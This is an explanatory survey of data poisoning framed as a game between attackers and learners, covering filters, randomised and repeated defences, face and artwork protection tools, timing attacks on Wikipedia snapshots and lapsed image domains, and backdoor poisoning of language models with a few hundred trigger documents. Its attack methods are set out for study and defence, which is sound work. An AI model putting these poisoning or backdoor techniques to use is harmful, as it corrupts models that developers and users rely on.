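A one-dimensional example shows how poison can move a filter. A class has 100 honest examples at 0, and the filter keeps everything within 10 of the average. If the filter uses the average of the honest examples, the attacker can place poison no further out than 10. If it uses the average of all the data, 30 poisoned examples at 13 raise that average to 3, and the filter then keeps everything up to 13. In general the attacker can reach 10(1 + ε), so a budget of 3% extends its reach only to 10.3. The real attack on MNIST had a larger effect because moving the centroids also rotated the slab. The effect was still small at low budgets, and the worst-case training loss was 0.12 with ε at 5% or less.

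The only thing the learner needs to know about the attacker is an upper limit on ε, and the certificate no longer applies if the attacker exceeds it. The learner needs to know much more about its own data. The calculation requires a clean dataset, a convex loss, and a filter that doesn't discard unpoisoned examples the model needs. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore recommend the certificate for comparing filters at the design stage, not for guaranteeing a model in use.

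Some datasets are hard to protect even with a perfect filter of this kind. On IMDB, a dataset of 25,000 reviews described by 89,527 word counts, adding 3% poisoned data raised the error rate from 12% to 23%, even though the filter used the true centroids. Most of those words have little to do with whether a review is favourable, so the attacker has many ways to change an example without moving it outside the permitted set.

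### Poison just inside the boundary

In the one-parameter example, the attacker put all its poison at 75, the highest value the learner accepted. An attacker has reason to do the same against any filter it knows, if poison does more damage the further it lies from the honest data. The filter then limits the damage per example but removes none of the poison. In the strongest attack that Steinhardt and colleagues found on MNIST, most of the poison was close to a single point on the filter's boundary.

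Koh and colleagues tested attacks designed to pass five filters at once. Two were the centroid filters, and the other three targeted examples with a high training loss, examples far from their nearest neighbours, and examples outside the main directions of variation in the data. Each filter removed 5% of each class, more than the 3% of poison. The table gives the percentage error rate under the filter that worked best against each attack.

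| Attack | Enron spam | IMDB reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 | 11.9 |
| Gradient ascent on the poison | 18.3 | too slow to run |
| Target model | 22.5 | 27.8 |
| Zero-sum with a target model | 23.7 | 29.2 |

None of the older attacks tested got past the filters. The zero-sum attack without a target model, for instance, reached only 10.0% on the Enron emails because the loss filter caught much of its poison. The new attacks succeeded partly because their poisoned examples resembled one another, and a filter that looks for isolated points will keep a strange example if enough others lie close to it.

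These attackers knew the learner's training method. Koh and colleagues also tested attackers who guessed it wrongly. When the learner penalised large weights only a tenth as much as the attacker expected, the error caused by the gradient attack fell below 10% under the sphere filter, while the zero-sum attack with a target model still caused 22%. When the learner used a different loss function, or made a single pass over the data instead of training to the optimum, the attacks still beat every filter except the loss filter, which now removed much of the damage. Keeping the training method secret may therefore help, mainly when the learner's filter depends on the trained model.

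The learner could also limit the damage by minimising the number of training errors instead of a convex loss. Suppose the best model for the clean data makes E errors on N clean examples. After the attacker adds εN poisoned examples, that model makes at most E + εN errors. The learner picks the model with the fewest total errors, so its errors on the clean examples can't exceed E + εN. A 3% budget could then add at most 3 percentage points to the clean training error, compared with the 21 points of test error that the best attack added on Enron. Convex losses lack this protection because a single badly fitted example can have an enormous loss. However, minimising the number of errors is computationally hard, even approximately.

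A more practical protection is to fit the filter to data the learner knows to be clean. Ou (2020), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Defence Algorithms Against Data Poisoning Attack*, tested learners that start with a clean batch and then receive poisoned data over ten days. With the loss filter, the learner trained a first model on the clean batch and rejected any later example with a loss above 1. This reduced the attack's effect to an insignificant level, but it also removed 9% of the honest examples in a spam dataset and 0.6% of those in MNIST. Koh and colleagues' loss filter had no clean batch to start from, so the poison could shift the model that the filter relied on.

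The sphere filter did much worse than Steinhardt and colleagues' results suggest. On MNIST it stopped the attack only when it was strict enough to reject more than half of the honest examples. Ou deducted 0.2 points of accuracy for each per cent of honest data lost, so this counted as a loss of over 10 points. The two studies measured different things, although Ou regards the result as contradicting the earlier finding. Steinhardt and colleagues combined the sphere with a slab, and their bound assumes that the learner keeps all its honest examples.

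### Choosing the filter at random

An attacker can place poison just inside the filter's boundary only if it knows where the boundary is. *Mixed Strategy Game Model Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Ou and Samavi, 2019) analyses a zero-sum game in which neither player knows the other's choice. The attacker chooses how far from the centroid to put the poison, and the learner chooses the filter's radius. Poison at distance r causes damage E(r) if the radius is at least r, and none otherwise. The learner also incurs a loss Γ for the honest examples it removes, which grows as the radius shrinks.

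As in the earlier game with a tight and a loose filter, definite choices are rarely stable. The learner keeps shrinking the radius and the attacker moves its poison inwards in response, until the harm from losing more honest data would outweigh the benefit of a smaller radius. The learner then prefers to stop filtering, and the attacker moves its poison far out again. Ou and Samavi find only one exception, when poison stops being useful at exactly the distance where tightening the filter stops being worthwhile, and they expect this to be very rare.

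They prove that a randomised equilibrium always exists, and that the learner's part of it has a simple property. For every radius r that the learner might use, the product

E(r) × P(the filter's radius is at least r)

must be the same. Otherwise the attacker would avoid some of these radii, and the learner could loosen the filter there at no risk.

Suppose poison does 4 points of damage at the smaller of two filter radii and 8 at the larger, and that removing honest data adds 3 points of loss at the smaller radius and none at the larger. A learner that always uses the smaller radius loses 4 + 3 = 7 points, and one that always uses the larger loses 8. If it uses each half the time, poison at the smaller radius still does 4 points of damage, while poison at the larger is filtered out half the time and does 8 × 0.5 = 4 on average. Lost honest data adds 1.5 points on average, for a total loss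 of 5.5.

With many possible radii, an exact solution is hard to compute. Ou and Samavi's algorithm fixes the number of radii, sets the probabilities by the rule above, and adjusts the radii by gradient descent to reduce the total loss. They tested it with a support vector machine on 4,601 emails, with the attacker controlling 20% of the training data. A mixture of two filters, which removed 5.8% and 15.7% of the data, was 85.6% accurate. A mixture of three was 86.1% accurate, and adding more made little difference. Both mixtures did better than any single filter they tried, though they report the single-filter results only in a graph.

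The two mixtures are hard to reconcile. For the first, the equal-product rule implies that poison just inside the 15.7% filter does 51% as much damage as poison just inside the 5.8% filter. For the three-filter mixture, whose strictest filter removes 16.3% of the data, the rule implies 33% for poison just inside that filter. Removing another 0.6% of the data seems unlikely to cut the damage by a third, so at least one mixture is probably a rough approximation.

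To choose the probabilities, the learner has to estimate the damage done by poison at each distance, the loss from filtering, and the number of poisoned examples. It can do this by attacking its own model, but a wrong estimate can make randomising worse than using a fixed radius. In the two-radius example, suppose far poison does 12 points of damage instead of 8. A learner that uses each radius half the time then loses 6 + 1.5 = 7.5 points, more than if it had always used the smaller one. Randomising also helps only on average. Far poison does its full damage whenever the learner draws the larger radius, so the method suits a learner that trains repeatedly better than one that can afford only a single run.

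### Whether to filter and what to inspect

A learner may also randomise over whether to defend itself at all. *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2026) studies this choice in federated learning, where vehicles train on their own data and share model updates. Attacking and defending both use resources. If an attack is worthwhile only against an undefended learner, and the damage a defence prevents outweighs the resources it uses, neither side can settle on a fixed choice.

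Suppose an attack does 10 units of damage without the defence and 4 with it, and the attacker spends 7 units to attack while the learner spends 3 to defend. In equilibrium the attacker attacks half the time, because the learner spends 3 units on a defence that saves 6 when there is an attack. The learner also defends half the time, which makes the attacker's expected gain from an attack equal to the 7 units it spends, and loses 5 units on average. The right frequency of defence depends on how much the attacker must spend, which the learner can only estimate. If the learner believes that an attack takes 9 units, it will defend only one time in six. The attacker then gains 9 units for the 7 it spends, attacks every time, and raises the learner's average loss to 9.5.

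Human inspection raises a similar problem because people can't check everything. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (2026) proposes, as a direction for research, treating the auditing of training data and human feedback as a Stackelberg security game. The learner would commit to a policy for using its limited auditing resources, and the attacker would then choose which data to corrupt.

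For example, a learner might have two data sources but be able to inspect only one. Undetected poison would do 6 units of damage in the first source and 3 in the second. If the learner always inspects the first, the attacker poisons the second and the learner loses 3. If it inspects the first with probability 2/3 and the second otherwise, the expected loss is 2 whichever source the attacker poisons. This again depends on the damage estimates. If undetected poison in the second source would actually do 6 units of damage, the attacker would poison that source and cause an expected loss of 4.

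### Trimming data that arrive in rounds

Many learners collect data continuously, so both players can react to the previous round. *Interactive Trimming against Evasive Online Data Manipulation Attacks* (Fu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) studies a learner that removes all values above some percentile in every round. The attacker sees the previous round's threshold and chooses where to put its next poison.

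They begin with a single round, in which each player can be restrained or aggressive. The figures in this table are invented, but they rank the payoffs in the same order as their model.

| Learner's payoff, attacker's payoff | Mild poison | Extreme poison |
|---|---|---|
| Loose trimming | −3, 2 | −11, 10 |
| Tight trimming | −6, 0 | −6, 0 |

If the learner trims loosely, the attacker prefers extreme poison, and the learner then prefers to trim tightly. They end up with payoffs of −6 and 0, although both would prefer loose trimming and mild poison. When the rounds continue indefinitely, the learner can commit to a rule instead of a threshold: it trims loosely while the data stay good enough and punishes the attacker otherwise. This fails if both players know which round is the last. The attacker can't be punished after that round, so it has no reason to cooperate in it. The learner therefore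 can't use the last round as a threat in the round before, and the same reasoning rules out cooperation in every earlier round.

Fu, Ye and colleagues propose two such rules. The first, which they call tit-for-tat, switches permanently to tight trimming after the first round of poor data. This is harsher than the usual tit-for-tat, which resumes cooperating once the opponent does. The second, called elastic, tightens or loosens the next threshold in proportion to how extreme the last poison was.

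The first rule works only if the attacker cares enough about later rounds. Say that an aggressive attacker gains g per round and a restrained one gains c less. The attacker values each round at d times the one before, and aggression escapes notice with probability p. Restraint is worth (g − c)/(1 − d) in total and aggression is worth g/(1 − dp), so the attacker holds back if

c < g · d(1 − p)/(1 − dp)

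With d = 0.9 and p = 0.5, the learner can make the attacker give up to 82% of its gain. If aggression goes unnoticed 90% of the time (p = 0.1), the limit falls to 47%. For an attacker that values the future less, with d = 0.5 and p = 0.5, the limit is 33%. A learner that overestimates the attacker's patience may therefore demand too much and get no restraint.

The model also assumes that both sides know and accept the same standard of data quality. Honest data vary by chance, and in some privacy systems people add noise to their data, so a good round can look like a bad one. If that happens in 2% of rounds, there is a 64% chance that the permanent rule will be triggered by mistake within the first 50 rounds. This is why Fu, Ye and colleagues introduced the elastic rule.

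They tested both rules on a dataset of 600 examples in six classes, using a support vector machine and a large amount of poison (an attack ratio of 0.4).

| Learner's rule | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No poison | 96.8 |
| No trimming | 95.5 |
| Fixed threshold, poison placed at random above the 90th percentile | 95.1 |
| Fixed threshold, poison just below it | 94.9 |
| Tit-for-tat | 96.1 |
| Elastic, weak response | 95.6 |
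| Elastic, strong response | 95.7 |

The benefit is small. Tit-for-tat gained 0.6 points over no trimming (about four examples in 600), and the elastic rules gained about one point. In separate clustering tests, not trimming worked best when there was little poison, and the new rules were clearly better only when there was a lot.

Part of the gain may also come from the attacker's behaviour, because the attacker in the elastic tests follows a formula that makes it hold back. With a base threshold at the 90th percentile and the stronger response, trimming settles at about the 87.3rd percentile and poison at about the 85.7th. An attacker trying to do as much harm as possible would move its poison up to the threshold. The attacker that faced the fixed threshold did almost that, so the tests compare different attackers as well as different rules.

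Fu, Ye and colleagues report that an attacker does better by following the equilibrium strategy than by departing from it, but their figures give little support for this. As the attacker moved towards that strategy, poison fell from 22.7% to 14.4% of the data that survived elastic trimming. The attacker could still have gained if the remaining poison was more harmful, but the table reports only the amount.

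They use the term "Stackelberg equilibrium" for the state in which both players settle. They derive it by analogy with mechanics, treating the players' payoffs like moving physical objects, rather than by working out the learner's best commitment. The analogy predicts that payoffs under the elastic rule will oscillate for ever, but the formulas in the experiment converge.

### Attackers that need to be accepted

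In the trimming game, the learner has to give the attacker a reason to hold back. Some attackers already have one, because they earn nothing when the learner rejects their data. *Game of Coding* (2024) introduced a game with such attackers, and a 2026 overview, also called *Game of Coding*, relates it to decentralised machine learning, in which a learner pays strangers to do part of the work on their computers. The data here are the results of computations, not training examples, but the learner faces a similar decision about which data to accept.

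In the simplest version, the learner receives two reports of the same number, one honest and one from the attacker, and doesn't know which is which. If they are close enough, it accepts them and uses the midpoint. The learner publishes its acceptance threshold in advance, often as code on a blockchain, so the learner is the leader. *Game of Coding for Vector-Valued Computations* (2026) describes why the attacker then limits its own distortion. It wants a large error, but its report earns a reward and has an effect only if accepted.

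Suppose the honest report misses the true value by a random amount between −1 and 1, and the attacker reports a value that is too high by a. It maximises the average error of the midpoint multiplied by the probability of acceptance. Its best responses to two thresholds are:

| Largest accepted gap | Attacker's a | Reports accepted | Average error when accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.67 | 67% | 1.00 |
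| 3 | 2.33 | 83% | 1.25 |

The looser threshold gives the learner an answer more often, but a less accurate one. The learner should choose the tighter threshold if an accepted answer is worth 2 units minus its error, and the looser one if it is worth 3 units minus its error. *Game of Coding under Computation-Dependent Adversarial Noise* (2026) finds the same trade-off in larger games, including some where the attacker adapts its distortion to the input.

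To fill in such a table, the learner must know what the attacker wants. An attacker that only wants to deny the learner an answer can send an absurd value every time, and the learner will reject every pair at either threshold. Even knowing the attacker's payoff may not be enough, since distortions that are equally good for the attacker can differ in how they affect the learner.

*Game of Coding With an Unknown Adversary* (2025) drops the assumption that the learner knows the attacker's payoff. The learner commits to a threshold in each of many rounds, adjusting it based on the attacker's responses. *Learning from Acceptance* (2026) also uses the record of which reports passed, but assumes that the attacker maximises only its payoff in the current round.

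A more patient attacker could exploit this. In the example, it earns 0.67 per round at the tighter threshold and 1.04 at the looser one. If sending unacceptable reports for ten rounds persuaded the learner to loosen the threshold, the attacker would lose 6.7 units and recover them within 18 rounds. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (2019) identifies the same weakness in security games, where algorithms that learn the best commitment from an attacker's behaviour had relied on that behaviour being truthful.

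### Players that think a few steps ahead

An equilibrium assumes that each player fully accounts for the other's reasoning, but real players may stop after a few steps. In *Recursive reasoning-based training-time adversarial machine learning*, Chen, Dai and colleagues model an attacker that perturbs the small batches of data used in training and a learner that tries to protect them. Each player reasons about the other to a limited depth, and existing attacks and defences correspond to different depths.

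In the filter game, for example, an attacker that ignores filters puts its poison at a distance of 10. A learner that expects this sets its filter radius just below 10. An attacker that expects this filter moves its poison just inside the radius, and a learner that expects that move tightens the filter again. Most of the attacks on neural networks described earlier stop after one step of this reasoning, because they account for ordinary training but not for a filter.

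Chen and colleagues report that deeper reasoning improves a player's performance but takes more computation, and that their method matches or beats the best earlier attacks and defences on standard image datasets. In the filter game, however, the learner must also judge how many steps ahead the attacker reasons. If the attacker places its poison at 10 but the learner expects a more sophisticated attacker and sets its radius at 8, the filter catches no more poison than with a radius just below 10, and it also removes the honest examples in between.

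## Who moves first when real training data are collected

The games described so far start from an assumed order of moves. Collecting real training data takes longer and has more steps:

1. A training recipe becomes known. It covers the data sources, the filters, the type of model and the training procedure. The learner may publish it, or outsiders may guess it from earlier models.
2. The attacker places poison where the learner is likely to collect data.
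3. The learner, or an organisation that supplies it, collects the data.
4. The learner filters the data.
5. The learner trains the model.
6. The learner trains again later, on old data, new data or both, and perhaps with a different recipe.

The attacker-led game describes steps 2 to 5. The attacker commits to its data before training begins, but it can work out the learner's response only if it knows the training recipe. The game therefore also assumes that the learner chose a recipe in step 1 and will stick to it.

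Write r for the recipe and T_r(x) for the parameters it produces when the data contain the poison x. The attacker in Lu and colleagues' game looks for

max_x ℓ(T_r(x))

with r fixed and known. A learner that expects its recipe to become known should choose the r that makes this maximum as small as possible, which makes the learner the leader. If the learner instead chooses its recipe after collecting the data, and can tell which recipe resists the poison, the attacker can secure only

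max_x min_r ℓ(T_r(x))

which is never larger. If neither player sees the other's choice, the game is simultaneous, whatever the dates on which they acted. In the earlier filter example, these three cases cost the learner 2, 1 and 1.8 points.

### Photographs of faces

Some companies collect photographs from the web to train facial recognition models. Fawkes and LowKey are public tools that perturb a person's photographs before they go online, so that a model trained on them fails to recognise that person in an unaltered photograph. The attacker is the person in the photographs, who wants the model to fail only on their own face.

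*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) describes two versions of this game. In the static version, the attacker perturbs a set of photographs, the learner trains on them once, and the attacker wins if the model misidentifies a new, unperturbed photograph. In the other version, which has many rounds, the attacker posts new photographs each round and the learner adds them to its collection. Both players can change their methods between rounds, but the attacker can't change a photograph that the learner has already copied.

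This restriction stops the contest from becoming an arms race. Suppose that in round 5 the learner finds a training method that resists the perturbations from rounds 1 to 4. It can then train only on the photographs from those rounds, so a better perturbation in round 6 doesn't help the attacker. The old photographs stay useful because faces change slowly. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues cite evidence that a model trained on pictures of someone at 20 can still recognise the person at 30.

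If R_t is the set of recipes available at time t, a published perturbation x can be sure of causing only

min_{r ∈ R_t} ℓ(T_r(x))

This figure can fall as researchers invent new recipes, but it can't rise, because the old recipes remain available. Even if researchers had only a 20% chance each year of inventing a recipe that defeats a given perturbation, the perturbation would have just an 11% chance of lasting ten years.

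Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested the tools on photographs of 530 celebrities. In each test, one person perturbed all their training photographs, and the learner identified new photographs by finding the most similar face in its collection. With a standard model, the learner misidentified unprotected people 8% of the time and protected people 55% to 77% of the time.

They then gave the learner access to the tools. The learner ran them on photographs of other celebrities and trained its model to recognise each person in both the clean and the perturbed versions. The model then recognised people who had used the tools as reliably as it recognised everyone else. The learner can do this without knowing how a tool works, and it is hard to deny the learner access to a tool meant for the general public. A separate model could also detect perturbed photographs with 99.8% precision and recall, so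 the learner could discard them if it had any clean photographs of the same person.

A learner that knew nothing about the tools could succeed by switching to a different model. Version 1.0 of Fawkes caused a 100% error rate on the model its designers had targeted, but it failed against two newer ones, MagFace and an adapted version of OpenAI's CLIP. LowKey worked against MagFace, but the adapted CLIP model misidentified LowKey users only 16% of the time, which is still about twice its error rate on clean photographs.

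These results show that the perturbations don't carry over to every model. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues present the results as evidence that a learner can just wait for better models, but the dates don't quite support this. CLIP appeared in January 2021 and MagFace in March, both before version 1.0 of Fawkes came out in April, so a learner facing that version would not have needed to wait for either model. LowKey came out in the same month as CLIP.

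Another of their experiments better tests whether the learner gains by waiting. They perturbed ordinary photographs to fool four image classifiers from 2015, then tested later classifiers on them. The original four never had the correct label among their top five predictions. A network from December 2015 did 36% of the time, and one from October 2020 did 86% of the time, compared with 97% on clean images. Progress was uneven, and two of the 2019 networks reached only 61%. The experiment attacked trained models rather than poisoning their training data, but Fawkes and LowKey rely on the same kind of perturbation.

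An attacker also gains little by switching to a better tool halfway. When half of a person's photographs carried the original Fawkes perturbation and half version 1.0, the model that version 1.0 had completely defeated made errors only 6% of the time. Even one unprotected photograph greatly weakened the protection. Most people already have unprotected photographs online, and a learner could choose to use only those that predate the first tools.

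Radiya-Dixit and colleagues say that a public tool might stop a learner from training against it by giving each user a secret random element, so that the learner can't reproduce that user's perturbations. Nobody had built such a tool, and it wouldn't protect against a learner that switches to a model the perturbations don't fool. The order of moves is reversed if people instead change their appearance in front of the camera, because they then act after the learner has fixed its model, as spammers do in Brückner and Scheffer's game.

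### Protection tools for artists

Artists face a similar problem with image generators. A forger can fine-tune a generator on a few pictures by one artist and produce new pictures in the same style. Glaze perturbs the artist's pictures to prevent this. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that Glaze picks a target style moderately different from the artist's own. It then shifts the picture towards that style in the features a model extracts, while limiting the visible change. A related tool, Nightshade, tries to damage the model itself. According to the University of Cambridge (2025), it makes a model associate the artist's style with unrelated concepts.

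Here the artist is the attacker and must guess how the forger, who is the learner, will train. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, showed how much the protection depends on that guess. They fine-tuned a generator on Glaze-protected pictures by ten artists, using a standard public script that differed slightly from the one Glaze's designers had tested with. They asked people to compare these forgeries with forgeries made from unprotected pictures. If the protection had no effect, people should prefer each kind half the time. They preferred the forgeries made from protected pictures 30% of the time, although the forger had not tried to remove the protection. Hönig and colleagues calculate that Glaze's original tests implied at most 10%.

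A forger who tried to defeat the protection could do better. The most effective simple method was to add random noise to the protected picture and then clean it up with a model designed to enlarge images. The median preference for the resulting forgeries was above 40% for each of Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. The judges were online workers, not artists, though a few artists also told the researchers that the forgeries worked.

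Glaze's designers responded with version 2.1, which countered these particular methods. The update could protect new pictures but not the copies that forgers already had. Hönig and colleagues conclude that artists are at a disadvantage because "they have to act first", and they expect any future tool to have the same problem.

Later work made the forger's task easier. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) used the public tools to generate protected pictures and trained a model to recognise and remove the perturbations. The model detected 99.98% of pictures protected by Nightshade and flagged no clean ones. The method works partly because Glaze's perturbations contain patterns that recur across pictures.

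LightShed still needs examples from the protection tools. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, removed protections with general-purpose image models and prompts as simple as "Denoise this image". Three of their eight case studies were on the imitation of artists, and the rest were on topics such as watermarks and protection against deepfakes. Their method did better than specialised removal methods, including LightShed, in the four studies that compared them.

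Pleimling and colleagues also tried to build perturbations that anticipated their own removal method, for two of the protection schemes, and failed both times. More capable image models removed the protections more effectively, so the protection on a picture published today will probably become easier to remove. They see some promise in hiding the protection in an image's broad, low-frequency structure, but a watermark that uses this approach disappeared when they cropped 0.7% of the image.

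The disadvantage of acting first depends on what the attacker wants. An artist who wants lasting protection loses if any forger finds a training recipe that works. An attacker that wants to damage a company's next model needs the poison to work only against the recipe the company uses for that training run. If the company finds a better filter a year later, it can retrain, but it has already paid for the damaged model and may have used it for months.

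### Datasets with a published list or timetable

The attacker in a web-scale attack can know in advance what the learner will collect. In the lapsed-domain attack that Carlini and colleagues described, the dataset's maintainers move first by publishing a list of image URLs, and the attacker reads it before deciding which domains to buy.

Only learners that download the pictures after the attacker buys the lapsed domains receive the poison. To estimate how many learners that might be, Carlini and colleagues bought some of these domains and recorded the requests to them. They served no poison, but counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. An attacker who owned the domains could also change the pictures again at any time, and only learners that downloaded them afterwards would get the new version.

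Wikipedia is a harder target because editors usually undo malicious changes within minutes. But many training sets use its official snapshots, which it takes on the 1st and 20th of each month. Each snapshot copies the articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when an article would be copied, usually to within about 30 minutes. A malicious edit made just before then stays in the snapshot even if an editor soon removes it from the live site. The researchers estimated that, without defenses such as bans and edit limits, an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way.

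Both attacks exploit an early commitment, either to a list or to a timetable. The remedies change what the players can observe or when they act. For image lists, maintainers can publish a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes if the file changes at all. A learner that checks the hashes will reject any image replaced after indexing, so the attacker has to act before the list exists.

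Six of the datasets adopted these integrity checks, and the most popular download program can now run them. However, the checks also reject pictures with harmless changes, such as resizing. Of the 3.3 million pictures in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. A learner that required a match would have lost 62% of the available pictures. Three datasets published after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

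For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed two remedies. One is to take the articles in random order over 24 hours, so that an attacker doesn't know when the learner's snapshot will reach each one. Since editors take 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism, this should protect about 90% of articles. The other is to hold each snapshot back for a while and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime, which lets the learner's side respond after the attack. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but the paper lists no change to the snapshots.

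### Text for language models

Someone who plants text for a language model usually can't choose what the learner will collect. In Graf and colleagues' analysis of planted comments, website owners decide whether a page accepts comments, the crawler's operator decides how to copy the page, and the developer decides what to keep. In their simulation, about 29% of pages passed the developer's general rules on length, repetition and similar features. Of those, 40% passed the language filter, and 47% of the pages that were left passed the quality filter.

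An attacker can anticipate these steps much more easily if the developer publishes them. Olmo, DCLM and FineWeb publish their data sources and the tools used to select text, so an attacker can run the filters on its own comments and rewrite them until they pass. The developer then moves first by publishing the recipe, and the attacker responds, much as spammers respond to a published filter. If the recipe is secret, the attacker has to guess it. The developer sees the planted text before training but can't tell which of billions of documents are malicious, so in practice neither player sees the other's choice, and the game is closer to a simultaneous one.

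In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) examined how much of this text an attacker needs. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more clean text. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, but with 100 the attack failed.

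The documents averaged 1,680 tokens (words or parts of words), so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. As a fraction of the training data, the attack on the largest model was about 22 times smaller, yet its effect was similar. Earlier studies had assumed that the attacker controlled a percentage of the data, such as 0.1%, which for the largest model would be about 155,000 documents of this length.

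This result concerns backdoors and doesn't show that 250 documents could lower a model's accuracy on everything. In the earlier one-parameter example, ten poisoned examples at 75 moved the parameter from 20 to 25. With 10,000 honest examples instead of 100, they would move it only to about 20.05. Now suppose the model has a second parameter that it uses only for inputs with a trigger, and that only the ten poisoned examples contain the trigger. The second parameter becomes 75, however many honest examples there are, because only the poisoned examples affect it. A real network doesn't process triggered and ordinary inputs this separately, so the example explains only part of the result.

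For indiscriminate poisoning, a fraction still makes sense. If p is the poisoned share of the training set, the one-parameter model moves to 20 + 55p, and its average squared error on honest data rises by 3,025p². Halving the share therefore cuts the damage to a quarter. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* tests how the damage depends on this share in language models. Its measure of damage, Δ, is the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, where perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. The results approximately follow

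Δ ≈ C pᵃ

where C and a are constants for a given model at a given stage of training.

The paper proves that the exponent a should normally be 2, as in the one-parameter model, if the training loss depends smoothly on the poisoned share and the clean model is at a well-defined minimum. But the exponents in its experiments were not whole numbers. The paper suggests that this is because models learn some things from rare but influential examples. Limiting the influence of extreme examples protects the model against poison but also discards some of that information, and the best compromise changes with the amount of poison.

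Whatever the exponent, the law implies that a fixed number of poisoned documents does less damage as the learner adds clean data, provided the constants stay the same. With a = 1.5, ten times as much data would reduce the damage by a factor of about 32. In the experiments, however, both a and C grew with model size and changed during training, so these figures can't be assumed to hold for larger models.

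At Graf and colleagues' inclusion rate of 0.13%, an attacker would need to try about 190,000 random pages to get 250 documents into a training set. Most of those attempts would fail because the page doesn't accept comments. An attacker who tried only pages that accept comments would need about 6,300 by the same figures, provided the crawler visited those pages again.

But 250 comments contain much less poisoned text than 250 of Souly and colleagues' documents, since the comments in the simulation averaged 37.5 words. Some developers also use a model to rewrite web text before training, and Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the effect of gibberish but preserved about two thirds of planted false claims.

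The learner acts again after pretraining, when it fine-tunes the model to follow instructions. Graf and colleagues planted text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and measured how often the model preferred the favoured company. When the planted text made up 0.1% of the training tokens, it raised this preference by 19 percentage points in a 1.3-billion-parameter model. After fine-tuning on clean data, only 2.6 points of the increase remained, even though the learner had not looked for the poison or adapted its training to it. An attacker that planned only for the first training run would have greatly overestimated the lasting effect. Souly and colleagues likewise found that further training on clean text slowly weakened one of their backdoors, but they didn't test a full safety fine-tuning process.

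Real poisoning campaigns are less like a single move than the experiments are. Poison Fountain, which Landymore describes, promises website owners "a practically endless stream of poisoned training data", so its organisers could change the data if developers learned to filter it. Hershkovitz describes the Pravda Network, a Russian-linked operation that has placed manipulated material on the web and in several language editions of Wikipedia. A developer may collect that material years later for a model that didn't exist when the operation began. The operators can't calculate that model's response, but they don't need to if publishing costs little and they are willing to continue.

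### Models that learn continuously

Some attacks on AI systems don't involve training data at all. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) reports on a Reddit group with 46,000 followers that discusses ways to feed false information to AI systems. The article's main example is a DuckDuckGo AI search summary that wrongly stated that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Search summaries usually draw on web pages retrieved when someone asks a question, so the false claim may never have been in a training set. In that case, the model was already fixed when the page appeared, so the learner moved first.

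When a spam filter retrains every day, a spammer who sends a message moves second against today's filter, which is already fixed, and first against tomorrow's, which may be trained on that message. A message that is good for getting past today's filter may be bad for corrupting tomorrow's, and vice versa. The long lists of legitimate words in the 2008 attack, for example, were meant to spoil later filtering, whether or not the messages containing them reached anyone.

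Suppose a provider receives a million honest messages a day and retrains its filter every night on the last 30 days of mail. If a spammer sends 30,000 poisoned messages on one day, they amount to a budget of ε = 0.1% and drop out of the data after 30 days. To reach and hold a budget of 3%, the spammer has to send 30,000 every day. The spammer can change the messages each day after seeing which ones get through, and the provider can change its filter just as often. Neither player makes a lasting commitment, so a repeated game fits best. If one side adapts much more slowly than the other, it becomes the leader, as Zrnic and colleagues argue.

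The provider also chooses how long to keep mail in the training set. A shorter window removes old poison sooner but makes each day's mail a larger part of the training set. With a window of one day, the spammer's 30,000 messages would reach ε = 3% immediately. In the extreme case, a system learns from each conversation as it happens. Hershkovitz cites Tay, a Microsoft chatbot whose behaviour users quickly changed in 2016 by talking to it. Those users could see the effect of their messages and try again, which a person who posts a perturbed photograph can't do.

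The table compares the order of moves in these cases.

| Case | First commitment | What the players see | Who can revise | Closest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face photographs | The person posts perturbed photographs | The learner sees the photographs and can use the public tool | The learner; the person can't change copied photographs | Attacker leads, and the learner chooses its recipe afterwards |
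| Artists' pictures | The artist publishes protected pictures | The forger sees the pictures and usually has the tool | The forger; the artist can protect only new pictures | Attacker leads, and the learner chooses its recipe afterwards |
| Image lists and Wikipedia snapshots | The maintainers publish a list or timetable | The attacker sees what will be collected or when | The attacker, until collection; the maintainers, in later releases | Learner's side leads, then the attacker |
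| Pretraining with a public recipe | The learner publishes its sources and filters | The attacker can test its text; the learner can't easily recognise poison | The learner, before the final model or in the next one | Learner leads with the recipe, then the attacker with the data |
| Pretraining with a secret recipe | The attacker plants text | Neither player sees the other's choice clearly | Both, between models | Simultaneous |
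| Daily spam filter | Neither makes a lasting commitment | Each sees results from earlier rounds | Both, every day | Repeated; the slower player leads |
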